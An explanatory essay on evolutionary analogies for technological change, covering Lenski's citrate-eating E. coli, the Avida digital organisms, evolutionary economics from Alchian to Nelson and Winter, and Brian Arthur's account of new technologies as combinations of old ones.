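# Evolutionary analogies for the gradual accumulation of technology and AI capabilities

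## What evolution means, and how small genetic changes give organisms new abilities

Evolutionary analogies for technology compare how living things change over generations with how tools, production methods and machines change over time. Writers have drawn such comparisons since the nineteenth century, usually to explain how a long series of modest improvements can produce a new ability. Economists have applied the idea to firms, and historians have applied it to inventions. Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) took it up later and draw opposite conclusions from it. Some expect AI capabilities to build up in increments that everyone can watch, while others cite the same biology, particularly human evolution, and expect small improvements to end in a sudden jump.

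That quarrel is partly about facts, but it also arises because both sides use the words "evolution" and "gradual" loosely. The biology is also more specific than the popular picture of slow and steady improvement.

### Variation, selection and inheritance

Variation is the appearance of differences between organisms or between versions of a technique. Selection is the process by which some variants survive or multiply more than others. Inheritance, which economists often call retention, is the passing on of a variant's features to later copies. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that evolution will occur wherever replication, variation and differences in fitness (expected success in reproduction) occur together. Dennett's conditions do not mention genes or even life, which makes the comparison with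 technology possible.

The counterparts are easy to find in a bacterium, but things people make usually have more than one candidate for each. The table gives the most natural ones.

| | Variation | Selection | Inheritance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterium | Errors in copying DNA (mutations) | Cells that grow faster leave more descendants | Daughter cells receive the parent's DNA |
| Hand tool | Makers shape the edge or handle differently, by accident or on purpose | Users keep, buy or imitate the versions that work | Apprentices copy their masters; old specimens and drawings survive |
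| A firm's method, such as a way of controlling stock | Branches and managers do the same work differently | Managers drop poor methods; firms with better ones grow | Staff train newcomers and write manuals; rivals imitate |
| AI model | Developers alter the training data, the network's design or the training procedure | Developers keep changes that raise test results; customers choose between products | The next model reuses code, data and methods, sometimes the trained parameters themselves |

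The match is loosest for the AI model. Between one model and the next, developers try out variants and keep some of them, much as a breeder would. Within a single training run, however, an algorithm calculates which direction to adjust each of the model's numerical parameters to reduce its errors, adjusts them all, and repeats this many thousands of times. The steps are tiny, but there is no population of competing variants to select from. Inheritance also differs, since a toolmaker can combine a blade from one tradition with a handle from another, whereas a bacterium that reproduces by division has one parent. Mutations have no purpose, but people usually have one when they change a tool, a method or a model.

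### What "gradual" can mean

Calling a process gradual can mean that it proceeds by incremental change, with each step altering only a small part of an existing design. It can also mean that performance improves smoothly, without a discontinuity (a jump far above what the earlier trend predicted). Often it means only that the process takes a long time.

The speed of change, the size of each step and the size of its effect can vary independently. A web company that releases forty small software fixes a day changes quickly in small steps, while a steelworks that replaces its whole plant once in thirty years changes slowly in very large ones. A small step can also have a large effect. When a burglar tries the numbers of a combination lock one after another, the change that opens the safe is no larger than the ones before it.

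Arguments about gradual technological change also often conflate four quantities: the effort that goes in (money, labour, computing power, number of trials), the design, its performance on some measure, and its effect on the world. Suppose that a firm spends the same sum every year on a translation program, its engineers rewrite a few per cent of the code each year, and the error rate falls by a tenth each year. The firm's customers keep employing human translators until errors are so rare that nobody needs to check the output, then dismiss them within months. The effect is abrupt even though there was no sudden change in effort, design or performance. The error rate at which the customers switch is a threshold, a value beyond which a small further change has a large effect. Smooth improvement in performance therefore does not rule out abrupt effects.

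An organism or a machine may get better at a task it can already do, or it may gain a qualitatively new capability, meaning that it can do a kind of task that earlier versions could not do at all. The evolutionary comparison is supposed to explain how new capabilities arise, which is an old problem in biology.

### Old parts in new roles

A genetic variant spreads because it helps the organisms that carry it now, or at least does them little harm, so natural selection cannot build towards an organ that will be useful only once it is finished. Darwin saw that this was a problem for explaining the eye, which is much too complex to have appeared in one step. He answered that the intermediate forms were useful themselves, sometimes in different ways from the final one. A patch of light-sensitive cells lets an animal distinguish day from night. If the patch lies in a pit, the animal can also sense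 where the light comes from. Narrowing the pit's opening produces a dim image, and a lens makes the image brighter.

Exaptation is the use of an existing feature for a function it was not selected for. Stephen Jay Gould and Elisabeth Vrba coined the term in 1982. Feathers are the standard example, because dinosaurs had them before any could fly, probably for warmth or display. Genes can take on new functions in the same way. Antarctic notothenioid fish have a protein that keeps their blood from freezing, and its gene evolved from the gene for trypsinogen, the inactive precursor of a digestive enzyme.

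Gene duplication makes it easier for genes to take on new functions. When a copying error leaves a cell with two copies of a gene, one copy can keep its original function while mutations alter the other. A mutation that would have killed a cell with only one copy may now be harmless. Duplication can also produce a new ability without changing the gene itself, by placing the extra copy beside a different genetic switch. Biologists have followed this second route mutation by mutation in a laboratory flask.

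### Bacteria that learned to eat citrate

In 1988 Richard Lenski's laboratory founded twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* from a single clone, and by 2018 they had evolved for more than 60,000 generations. *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population* (Blount, 2011) describes how researchers move 1% of each population into fresh medium every day, where the cells double between six and seven times before the next transfer. Every 500 generations they freeze a sample. The frozen cells stay alive, so researchers can revive a population from any of these samples and compete it against its descendants or let it evolve again.

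The medium contains a little glucose, which the bacteria eat, and about twelve times as many molecules of citrate, which they cannot eat. The excess is a historical accident. Bernard Davis added citrate to a similar medium around 1950 because it made penicillin kill more efficiently in one of his procedures, and later users of the recipe left it in. *E. coli* can process citrate inside the cell but cannot bring it in when oxygen is present. Microbiologists use this inability to help define the species, and Blount found only one earlier report, from 1982, of a spontaneous mutant that could bring citrate in under those conditions.

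On 25 January 2003, during that day's transfer, Tim Cooper noticed that one flask was much cloudier than the others. Earlier cloudy flasks had always been contaminated, so the laboratory discarded the culture and restarted it from the sample frozen at generation 33,000. Within three weeks the new culture also turned cloudy, and it eventually became about ten times as cloudy as the other populations. Its cells could grow with citrate as their only food, and they carried mutations otherwise found only in earlier generations of the same population, which ruled out contamination.

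Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, tested whether the population's particular history explained why the new ability took some fifteen years to appear, and why it appeared in only one population out of twelve. If the ability needed only one extremely rare mutation, a cell from any date would have had the same tiny chance of acquiring it. If other mutations had to come first, cells from later dates should do better. Blount therefore revived cells from many points in the population's past and let them evolve again. He found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor, and none among 9 trillion cells descended from 60 clones of the first 15,000 generations. Later clones did produce some. In the full tally, reported by Blount, Barrick and colleagues (2012) in *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental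 Escherichia coli population*, 270 revived clones yielded 17 citrate-using mutants. These came from 13 of the clones, all from generation 20,000 or later. The numbers are small, but they consistently suggest that other mutations had to come first.

The 2012 team sequenced the genomes of 29 clones and divided the evolution of the ability into three stages. In potentiation, early mutations made it possible for the ability to evolve. In actualization, a further mutation first produced it. In refinement, later mutations improved it enough to be useful.

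Actualization is the step the researchers could explain best. *E. coli* already has a gene, *citT*, for a transporter, a protein that carries citrate into the cell, but it normally uses the gene only during fermentation, without oxygen. In the citrate users, a stretch of 2,933 DNA letters that includes *citT* appears at least twice in a row. The join between the copies places one *citT* gene behind the promoter of a neighbouring gene, *rnk*. A promoter is the stretch of DNA where a cell starts to read a gene. The *rnk* promoter is active when oxygen is present, so the cell now makes the transporter when citrate and oxygen are both around. The transporter is as old as the species, and the duplication gave it a new use, which makes this a case of exaptation.

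Blount and colleagues checked this by building the arrangement. They inserted one copy of the *rnk* promoter in front of *citT* in a clone from generation 32,000 that could not yet use citrate, and the clone became barely able to use it. It took more than 60 hours after its glucose ran out to start growing on citrate, while the experiment moves cells to fresh medium every 24 hours. They also collected 13 descendants of a citrate user that had themselves lost the ability, and all 13 had lost the extra copy.

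The first citrate users had little advantage over their neighbours. According to Yong (2008), in *History restricts and guides the evolution of innovations*, they made up about a fifth of the population by generation 32,500 but only 1% by generation 33,000, because cells that lived on glucose alone had become better at it. The citrate users took over only after further mutations. Blount and colleagues attributed the improvement to additional copies of the new genetic arrangement. Early citrate users had between two and nine copies, and when the researchers gave a prepared clone many copies at once, it grew about as well as citrate users from generation 33,000.

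Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, drawing on work done after 2012, credit a different mutation. The CitT protein expels a molecule such as succinate for every citrate it takes in. A mutation near the gene *dctA* lets the cell pump the succinate back in, which keeps the exchange going. The 2012 team had seen this mutation but discounted it because another clone of the same age that lacked it grew better on citrate. The two accounts differ on which small changes made the ability effective, but in both it took more than one step to turn a trace of the ability into a useful form.

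The preparatory mutations have proved the hardest part. By generation 20,000 the population had split into three coexisting lineages. In the replays, 8 of the 37 clones tested from the lineage that later gave rise to the citrate users produced mutants that could use citrate, compared with 2 of 55 and 2 of 97 from the other two. Blount and colleagues inferred at least two preparatory mutations, one that occurred before the lineages separated and another that occurred only in the successful lineage. When they put many copies of the switched-on gene into cells of each kind, the ancestor and the other two lineages still grew poorly on citrate, so at least part of the preparation involved how the rest of the cell handled citrate once it was inside.

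The cells' progress toward using citrate was uneven. Leon and colleagues inserted a single switched-on copy of *citT* into the ancestor and into 23 strains from later dates. It may have raised the ancestor's fitness by about 1%, although they call the evidence relatively weak. It harmed 11 of the 23 later strains, cutting fitness by more than 20% in five of them. Mutations that helped the cells live on glucose had apparently closed off the route to citrate for a time, and others reopened it, though none of these mutations spread because it would one day help cells use citrate. In *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation*, Turner, Blount and colleagues (2023) trace the reopening to an earlier adaptation to acetate, a waste product that some of the cells excreted and others ate.

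Competition also affected whether the new ability survived. The duplication gave an advantage of about 2% when it first appeared. Early in the experiment, mutations with much larger benefits for growth on glucose were still common, and lineages carrying them would soon have displaced one with so small an advantage. By generation 31,000 such mutations had become rare, so a weak new ability could survive long enough to improve.

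Critics of the experiment have objected that the long wait is weak evidence of how hard the change is. *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* reports that bacteria given only citrate evolved the ability to use it many times independently, within 12 to 100 generations and through the same class of mutation. This is a fair correction to any claim that the ability needs 30,000 generations. It also fits Leon and colleagues' account, because a cell that grows weakly on citrate has no glucose-eating rivals to outgrow it when there is no glucose. The length of the wait depended on the combination of food, competitors and inherited mutations, and a different combination could shorten it enormously.

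The separate senses of "gradual" are easy to tell apart in this flask. The effort was nearly constant, because the same daily routine gave the bacteria a similar number of chances to mutate each day. The changes in design were small, and the decisive one affected fewer than 3,000 letters in a genome of about 4.6 million. Performance on citrate stayed at zero for about 31,000 generations, then became just measurable, and was strong by generation 33,000. The population grew several-fold, and people in the laboratory saw that the clear flask had turned cloudy.

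*What is adaptation by natural selection?* reports that over 50,000 generations, a typical population gained about 70% in fitness over the ancestor, and any two populations usually differed by only a few per cent. Someone who had plotted the twelve fitness curves up to generation 30,000 could have predicted fairly well how each would continue, but would have had no particular reason to expect that one population was about to acquire a new source of food.

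Blount and colleagues think that the sequence of preparation, first appearance and refinement is probably typical of many new functions, and a second case lends this some support. *The Genomic Basis of Evolutionary Innovation in Pseudomonas aeruginosa* describes four clones of a different bacterium that evolved to grow on an unfamiliar nutrient. In all four, a mutation first disabled the gene that repressed a set of transport genes, and a duplication of the whole set followed. But both cases involve microbes gaining access to a food, which is about the simplest kind of new ability, so it is unclear how far the pattern generalizes.

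### Programs that evolved logic

Lenski and his co-workers studied more complex abilities using organisms made of software. In a system called Avida, small programs copy themselves, with occasional random errors, and compete for the processing time they need to run. A program that performs a logical operation on numbers from its environment can be rewarded with more speed, which lets it make more copies. The experimenters rewarded nine operations, doubling a program's speed for the easiest and multiplying it by 32 for the hardest, EQU. EQU compares two strings of 32 binary digits and outputs a 1 wherever they match and a 0 wherever they differ. The programs had only one logical instruction, nand, and EQU takes at least five uses of it, correctly joined by other instructions.

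The ancestor was 50 instructions long and could only copy itself. Lenski and colleagues ran 50 populations with all nine operations rewarded, and 23 of them evolved EQU. They then ran 50 more in which only EQU was rewarded. None evolved it, although these populations produced more distinct programs on average, about 21 million against 12 million. In a further 360 populations, they withheld the reward for one or two of the simpler operations, in every possible combination, and 124 still evolved EQU, including at least one under each combination. EQU therefore did not depend on a reward for any particular simpler operation, but it evolved only when some simpler operations were rewarded.

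Because the computer recorded every ancestor, the researchers could trace a complete line of descent. In the population they studied most closely, EQU appeared at the 111th step at which an offspring differed from its parent. A single mutation produced it, but the first program to perform EQU had 60 instructions, and removing any one of 35 of them destroyed the function. The program also needed 22 of those 35 for simpler operations. The last mutation was small and gave the program a very valuable new ability, but nearly all of what that ability relied on was already in place and in use.

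Of the 111 steps, 45 raised fitness, 48 made no difference and 18 lowered it. The mutation just before EQU disabled one of the simplest operations and cut fitness by more than half. When the researchers reversed that mutation in the first program that could perform EQU, the program lost that ability, so EQU depended on a mutation that had been harmful when it first appeared.

One might object that the experimenters arranged the outcome by rewarding useful intermediates. Lenski and colleagues anticipated this and replied that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediates, and that the complex function never appeared without them. This is a sound defence of the theory, but the experiment cannot show whether a chain of useful intermediates existed for any real organ or machine, because the researchers set the rewards in advance. For a technology, one would have to find out whether somebody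 had a use for each half-finished version, or was willing to fund it without one.

### Punctuated equilibrium

In 1972 the palaeontologists Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould proposed that most species in the fossil record change little for millions of years, and that most change in form occurs in comparatively brief episodes, when a small isolated population becomes a new species. They called this pattern punctuated equilibrium. These episodes can last tens of thousands of years, so the pattern is not evidence that evolution leaps, as readers outside biology often assume. An animal that breeds once a year passes through 30,000 generations in 30,000 years, about as many as the citrate eaters took to appear, and a span of that length may occupy a single thin layer of rock. A palaeontologist who digs through the layer sees one form below it and another above, but the animals that lived through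 the change would have differed from their parents no more than animals usually do. Eldredge and Gould claimed that the rate of change is very uneven, which is compatible with steps of ordinary size throughout. The geneticist Richard Goldschmidt defended a different theory in 1940, that new kinds of organism arise in one generation through a single huge mutation, and few biologists accepted it. Palaeontologists still argue about how common the punctuated pattern is.

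## Evolutionary economists: firms search and markets select

Unlike bacteria, which don't choose their mutations, managers choose how their firms work. The textbook theory of the firm assumes that they choose whatever earns the most. Evolutionary economists doubt that managers know enough to do so. They argue that competent practice is found in most industries partly because firms that worked in other ways disappeared.

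### Profits without foresight

Armen Alchian, an economist at the University of California, Los Angeles, revived this argument in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (Alchian, 1950). He observed that "maximise your profits" cannot guide a firm's decisions when nobody can foresee their results. Suppose one investment has a higher average return but could ruin the firm, while another is safer but earns less on average. A manager may prefer one, but neither is the profit-maximising choice, because either might turn out to earn more.

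Whether a firm survives in the market depends on whether it makes a profit, not on what its managers intended. Its profits need only be positive, so it has to do better than its actual rivals but can fall well short of the best possible performance. Alchian compares this to a race, which the fastest runner wins even if everyone is loafing.

In Alchian's main illustration, thousands of motorists leave Chicago on roads they have picked at random, and only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict where cars will still be moving, although no driver planned anything. If the stations move to another road, the traffic moves too, even though no driver has changed course. Alchian applied the same reasoning to wages. Suppose wages rise and every employer surveyed says he has kept the same number of workers. Firms that happen to use less labour per machine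 now have lower costs than their competitors and survive more often, so the industry as a whole comes to use less labour per machine.

Long survival is therefore poor evidence of foresight. Alchian illustrated this with an example from the mathematician Émile Borel. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the player who won the first toss loses the lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. An observer who saw only those pairs might credit the leaders with skill.

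Alchian first assumed that firms act at random, though he did not believe it, to see how much the market could do without any foresight on their part. He then put some foresight back. Firms copy what successful firms seem to have in common, such as a customary mark-up on costs, and those that copy badly sometimes hit on something better. In his scheme imitation corresponds to heredity, innovation to mutation and positive profits to natural selection. He doubted that trial and error would lead a firm to the best method, and compared the firm to a short-sighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks, which may climb to the top of one rock without ever reaching the top of the mound. The market cannot make up for this, because it selects only among methods that somebody has tried.

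According to *One analogy can hide another* (2009), evolutionary economists regard Alchian's paper as the work that restarted their tradition, while mainstream economists value it as a defence of profit maximisation. Milton Friedman gave the classic version of that defence in 1953, arguing that if competition removes the firms that choose badly, the survivors behave as if they maximised profit, so economists may as well assume that they do. But in Alchian's account a firm only has to beat its existing rivals, so an entire industry could be far from the best. Nelson (1995), in *Recent Evolutionary Theorizing About Economic Change*, adds that the "as if" assumption explains little about why firms act as they do, and is only a start on predicting what they will do when conditions change.

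### A model of searching firms

Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter turned these ideas into a computer model. *Technical Change in an Evolutionary Model* (Nelson, Winter and Schuette, 1976) presents an early version, and the book *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (Nelson and Winter, 1982) sets out a full theory. Their basic unit is the routine, a firm's habitual way of doing something, which persists and which other firms can copy. Different routines govern production, how much the firm invests, and how it looks for better methods.

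*Evolutionary Theorizing on Economic Growth* (Silverberg and Verspagen, 1995) describes the growth model in detail. The model goes through these steps in each period.

1. **Production.** Every firm has some machinery and one technique, defined by the labour and the capital it needs per unit of output. All firms make the same product, so techniques differ only in what they cost to run.
2. **Wages and profits.** The firms' combined demand for labour, set against the supply, determines the wage. The wage and the technique then determine each firm's rate of return.
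3. **Growth.** A firm pays dividends, allows for wear and tear, and puts the rest of its profit into new machinery. A firm that makes losses shrinks.
4. **Search.** A firm that earns a return of at least 16% keeps its technique. A firm below that level either searches locally or imitates, and chance decides which. In local search it may discover an unused technique from a fixed pool, and it is likelier to find techniques close to its present one. In imitation it is likelier to pick up the techniques that already account for most of the industry's output.
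5. **Adoption.** The firm switches if it expects the new technique to pay better, though its estimate may be wrong.

Would-be firms with no machinery also search for techniques. One that finds a technique with an expected return above 16% has a one-in-four chance of entering the industry.

Firms in this model carry routines somewhat as organisms carry genes, but Nelson notes that a firm can replace its routines, whereas an organism keeps its genes for life. Firms also have no natural lifespan or size, so measuring how common a routine is requires weighting firms by their output. He prefers to start from a general idea of evolution, with partly random variation, systematic selection and some inertia, and to treat biology and economics as special cases of it.

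Nelson and Winter wanted to reproduce data that Robert Solow published in 1957 on the American economy in the first half of the twentieth century. Solow explained growth with an aggregate production function, a formula that gives the output of a whole economy from its total labour and capital, and attributed the growth those inputs did not explain to technical progress. The evolutionary model contains no such formula. Nelson and Winter calibrated it to Solow's data and ran it 16 times, once for each combination of high and low settings of four features: how local the search was, how much firms imitated, how much they paid in dividends, and how strongly search favoured labour-saving techniques. The simulated paths of output, capital, labour and wages broadly resembled the historical ones.

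The model reaches this result by a plausible route that nobody in it foresees. A firm that finds a better technique makes more profit and expands, which increases the demand for labour and raises wages. Higher wages make labour-saving techniques more profitable, so firms that come across one are more likely to adopt it, and capital per worker rises. Rising wages also hold down the return on capital.

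The match is weak evidence for the theory. Silverberg and Verspagen point out that it involves a single set of data, and that a new theory should produce new findings as well as explain those its rival already explains. They also cite a series of studies showing that an aggregate production function can fit national data well even when firms do not behave as the function implies. If so, a good fit to national totals cannot show which theory is right. Silverberg and Verspagen also find it "somewhat peculiar" to assume that firms look for innovations only when their performance is unsatisfactory. Many profitable companies run research laboratories. Nelson and Winter did show that a model can produce the familiar pattern of growth without assuming maximising firms.

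### How quickly a better technique spreads

Many later models describe selection with the replicator equation, which biologists use for competing types in a population. For techniques it can be written as

new share = old share × (growth factor of this technique ÷ average growth factor)

where the average gives each technique a weight equal to its current share. A technique that grows faster than average gains share, and the average itself rises as better techniques spread. Silverberg and Verspagen give the version for continuous time, in which a technique's share changes at a rate equal to the share multiplied by the gap between its growth rate and the average.

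Suppose a new technique accounts for 1% of an industry's output, and output made with it grows by 10% each period while output made with the old technique stays constant. The average growth factor is 0.01 × 1.1 + 0.99 × 1, or 1.001, so after one period the new technique's share is 0.01 × 1.1 ÷ 1.001, just under 1.1%. The ratio of new output to old starts at 1 to 99 and grows by 10% each period, so it takes about 48 periods to grow 99-fold, at which point the two outputs are equal.

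| Periods elapsed | Share of the new technique |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 10 | 2.6% |
| 20 | 6.4% |
| 30 | 15.0% |
| 40 | 31.4% |
| 48 | 49.5% |
| 60 | 75.5% |
| 80 | 95.4% |

With an advantage of 2%, roughly what the first citrate-eating bacteria had, reaching half would take 232 periods.

Market shares alone would show very little for 20 periods and then a rapid takeover between the 30th and the 60th. Yet the technique never improved, and its advantage was the same in every period. A surge in use is therefore no evidence of a breakthrough at that time.

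Selection in the equation cannot introduce a technique that no firm uses, because any multiple of a zero share is still zero. The industry's average growth factor therefore climbs from 1.001 towards 1.1, the growth factor of the best technique in use, and can go no higher. The statistician Ronald Fisher showed in 1930 that when each type has a constant fitness, average fitness rises at a rate equal to the variance in fitness, a measure of how much the types differ. In the example, the average rises about 25 times as fast when the two techniques have equal shares as it did at the start, and it barely moves once the new one has taken over. Drawing on work by Stanley Metcalfe and others, Nelson concludes that an industry in which firms use very unequal techniques can become much more productive merely by spreading the good ones, while an industry that has already adopted the best one needs a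 new technique to improve further.

### Dosi on paths and changes of path

An innovation can be a better version of an existing design or a different kind of design. The Italian economist Giovanni Dosi distinguished the two in a 1982 article, "Technological paradigms and technological trajectories". He took the word "paradigm" from Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, who argued that scientists normally solve puzzles within a framework they do not question and replace it only after enough anomalies have accumulated. Dosi defined a technological paradigm as a shared pattern for solving a class of technical problems, based on particular scientific principles and materials. A trajectory is the course of improvement while engineers keep to that pattern.

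Electronics was his main case. For decades, manufacturers made vacuum tubes smaller and more reliable. The transistor amplifies and switches currents as a tube does, but inside a solid piece of semiconductor, and no series of improvements to vacuum tubes would have produced one. Once manufacturers adopted it, they started along a new trajectory, fitting more and more transistors onto a chip.

Engineers on a trajectory still have to guess which design will work best. Nelson retells a case from the historian Walter Vincenti about aircraft of the late 1920s and early 1930s. As planes got faster, their fixed wheels became a serious source of drag, and designers knew of several ways to reduce it. They understood the constraints and agreed on the goal, but disagreed about which solution was best, and only trials showed that it was the retractable undercarriage. Variation within a paradigm is therefore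 partly blind, although professional knowledge narrows it a great deal.

Dosi thought that market demand alone could not explain where new paradigms come from. He attributed them to the interaction of scientific advances, economic conditions, institutions and problems that engineers could not solve on the old path. This list does not explain how these factors combine. The boundary between a new paradigm and another step on the old path also depends on whose perspective one takes. The jet was a new principle to engine makers, but an airline could treat it as one more increase in speed.

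### Mokyr on what techniques rest on

Joel Mokyr, an economic historian at Northwestern University, studied the knowledge that supports techniques. He shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics with Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt "for explaining innovation-driven growth" (The India Forum, *Innovation as Destiny*, 2025).

In *Useful Knowledge as an Evolving System*, Mokyr (2002) divides useful knowledge into two kinds. Propositional knowledge concerns how nature behaves. It includes science, but also a sailor's knowledge of the trade winds and a farmer's knowledge of how crops respond to fertiliser. Prescriptive knowledge consists of techniques, which are instructions much like recipes. Each technique rests on some propositional knowledge, which Mokyr calls its epistemic base. The narrowest possible base is just the knowledge that the technique works.

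He compares the two kinds, "very roughly", to genotype (an organism's genetic information) and phenotype (its body and traits). Genes limit what the body can be without fully determining it, and propositional knowledge limits techniques in a similar way. A society cannot build a nuclear reactor without advanced physics, but it may know everything needed for a wheelbarrow and still go centuries without one because nobody thinks of it.

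Mokyr also says the comparison fails in part because a technique that nobody uses can survive in an old engineering manual, unlike the genes of an extinct species. Historians still understand the theory that disease comes from an imbalance of bodily fluids, although doctors stopped acting on it long ago. Selection of knowledge is less clear-cut than selection of organisms, since people can half-believe a theory or use a remedy in case it works. Genes also have no equivalent of the width of an epistemic base.

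Mokyr uses the width of a technique's base to explain why progress stalls. People who know that a technique works, but not why, can repeat it and make small adjustments. They cannot tell which changes are worth trying, how to adapt it to new conditions or what else it might be good for, so improvement soon runs out. For example, the French confectioner Nicolas Appert learned to preserve food by heating it in sealed containers in the early 1800s, half a century before Louis Pasteur's work on microbes. Canners could copy the procedure, but they had no principled way to work out how long to heat a given food until bacteriologists took up the question in the 1890s. Mokyr holds that earlier bursts of growth ended because most techniques before 1800 had narrow bases, and that wider bases afterwards allowed growth to continue.

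The argument is persuasive for canning and medicine, but hard to test in general. Engineers improved steam engines for more than a century before physicists worked out thermodynamics, which seems to count against it. Mokyr can answer that the base also includes craftsmen's knowledge of pressure and metals, as his definition allows. But without a way to measure a base's width independently of later progress, it is easy to call a base wide just because the technique kept improving. The theory also traces new techniques to the knowledge behind them, which leaves the question of where that knowledge comes from. Mokyr asks how likely it was to arise, but doesn't settle the question.

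### Variety, history and the origin of new techniques

The best evidence for the evolutionary view is the large gaps in productivity between competing firms. Nelson cites many studies that find such gaps, and finds that they persist for years. Evolutionary models predict these gaps because firms search locally and take time to imitate each other. The gaps are hard to explain in a theory where every firm uses the best available technique. The evolutionary models also fit what economists know about diffusion, in which a better technique spreads both because the firms using it grow and because other firms copy them.

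The view also accounts for outcomes that depend on history. In the replicator example the advantage was fixed, so the better technique was bound to win. But if a technique becomes more attractive as more people use it, an early lead can decide the contest. Petrol, steam and battery cars competed around 1900. In models developed by the economists Brian Arthur and Paul David, a run of luck would have been enough for petrol to win, though the usual explanation is that it was the best of the three. Once petrol was ahead, inventors concentrated on it, oil companies built filling stations, and people bought the kind of car they had learned to drive. Others reply that steam and battery cars had serious defects, and Nelson treated the question as open. Battery cars have since returned with lithium-ion cells, which manufacturers first sold for portable electronics. This supports the argument about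 defects, because those cells did not exist when the early electric cars were built, though a larger market for electric cars might have led to better batteries sooner.

Explanations of this kind depend on their account of what selection favours, and they are circular if they infer fitness from survival alone. Profit is a reasonable criterion for aircraft or cars. In medicine and defence, professional judgement and politics decide much of what survives, and Nelson warns that a theory has little predictive power if it cannot be used to predict which influence will prevail.

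It is harder to explain where new kinds of technique come from. In Nelson and Winter's model, the pool of techniques is finite and complete before any firm starts to search. A firm can reach a distant technique through a chain of nearby ones, each of them profitable, but the modellers chose in advance what the pool contains and which techniques lie close together, just as Lenski's team chose which operations Avida would reward. Nelson says that in the growth models as a group, "no radically new technologies emerge."

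A later model by Gerald Silverberg, Dosi and Luigi Orsenigo deals with part of the difficulty. It has two technologies, one of which is potentially better but performs worse until firms have gained experience with it. Some firms recognise its potential and use profits from the old technology to pay for learning the new one. They may win the market, or they may fail while rivals learn from their experience for free. The model thus adds foresight, which natural selection lacks. It shows how an unfinished technology can survive until it is useful, but both technologies are available from the start. Brian Arthur later proposed that new technologies are combinations of old ones, which would allow the pool of technologies to grow from those already in it.

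## Brian Arthur and others: new technologies are combinations of old ones

Piston engines and jet engines both drive aircraft, but no series of improvements to a piston engine would have produced a jet engine. Arthur used this as his standard example of something that variation and selection cannot explain. In *Where Darwin doesn't fit* (2009), he accepted that they explain how helicopters and mobile phones improve, but denied that they explain how new kinds of technology begin. "Darwinian variation and selection kick in only once a technology exists", he wrote. He attributed new kinds to recombination, which means making something new by joining parts of existing things. A successful new technology can then become a part of later ones.

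### Parts, purposes and phenomena

Arthur's examples are mostly machines whose inventors we know. *Does Technology Evolve?* (Arthur, 2009) describes how Gary Starkweather invented the laser printer at Xerox in the early 1970s. Computers could then print only through what were in effect fast typewriters, and Starkweather wanted them to print images. He considered other methods, such as writing on cathode-ray screens, before he thought of having a computer steer a laser beam across the drum of a Xerox copier. Computers, lasers and copiers already existed, but combining them raised new problems. According to *Technology and Combinatorial Evolution* (Arthur, 2016), Starkweather had to modulate the beam, use a mirror to move it fast enough, and compensate for mirror faces that did not line up exactly. On this account, inventors solve problems with available parts, and each solution raises smaller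 problems of the same sort. *The structure of invention* (Arthur, 2007) describes invention as linking a need to an effect that someone can exploit to meet it.

Arthur recognised that combination alone cannot explain every new technology, because nobody could build a magnetic resonance scanner from flint and obsidian. New parts also come from learning to use natural phenomena. Radar, for example, relies on the fact that metal objects reflect radio waves, but only people who already had radio transmitters and receivers could use this effect.

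Some parts have many uses. In 1912 engineers built an amplifier around the triode, a type of vacuum tube. Amplifiers led to oscillators, which generate steady waves, and oscillators led to radio broadcasting. The triode also works as a switch in a slightly different circuit, and Arthur, in *What is Technology and How Does it Evolve?*, traces early computers to circuits made of such switches. The American sociologist William Ogburn had already written in 1922 that a society with more equipment has more to invent with, and that nobody could have invented the streetcar in the last ice age.

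Arthur thinks that combination and Darwinian change both occur in biology and technology, but in opposite proportions. Combination is rare in biology, though bacteria exchange genes and the complex cells of animals and plants began as unions of simpler ones. Darwinian change is common in technology, but it refines what combination has produced. The contrast is less sharp than he makes it. Lenski's bacteria gained the ability to use their new food when a copying error joined an existing transporter gene to an existing promoter, a very small combination of old parts.

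Nearly every device has parts, so it is almost trivially true that new technologies combine old ones. Arthur's claim about timing has more content. The parts must exist first, and a new kind of technology appears when someone joins them, rather than through gradual change from one ancestor. Small improvements may still determine when the combination becomes possible. Compressors and turbines were both familiar long before the jet engine, but in early gas turbines the compressor used up nearly all the power the turbine delivered. Engineers spent decades improving compressors and heat-resistant metals before enough power was left over to make the jet engine practical.

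### Building an adder from one kind of gate

Arthur and his colleague Wolfgang Polak tested the idea on a computer in *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model* (2004, published in *Complexity* in 2006). They used logic circuits as their technologies. A logic circuit turns binary inputs into binary outputs, so a truth table, which lists the output for every possible input, describes its function exactly. The simulation started with only the NAND gate, which outputs 0 when both its inputs are 1 and outputs 1 otherwise. Lenski's digital organisms also had to build on the NAND operation.

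Arthur and Polak also wrote a list of needs, meaning functions that a user of circuits might want. The list included negation, versions of AND and OR with up to fifteen inputs, circuits that compare two numbers, and adders for numbers of up to eight binary digits. It contained 87 needs, counting each size separately. Arthur and Polak would have preferred simulated users whose needs arose from their own activities, but used a fixed list to keep the model simple.

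At each step the computer picked up to twelve components and wired them together at random, without loops. Half the picks came from a group containing the NAND gate and any circuits that already met a need exactly. Most of the rest came from the other saved circuits. The computer then compared the new circuit with the list of needs, and kept it if it came closer to some need than any existing circuit, or did the same job as an existing one at lower cost. Each circuit it kept became a single component for later wiring and replaced the inferior circuit wherever that was in use.

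The computer could therefore keep a circuit that was only partly correct. TECH-712, for example, got two of the three output digits of a two-digit sum right and the lowest one wrong. The computer kept it because no other circuit came closer, and a later step added the wiring that corrected the error. One 4-bit adder combined a 3-bit adder with a full adder, a circuit that adds one column of digits and the carry from the previous column. It also contained a second 3-bit adder that did nothing, much as genomes contain stretches of DNA with no function.

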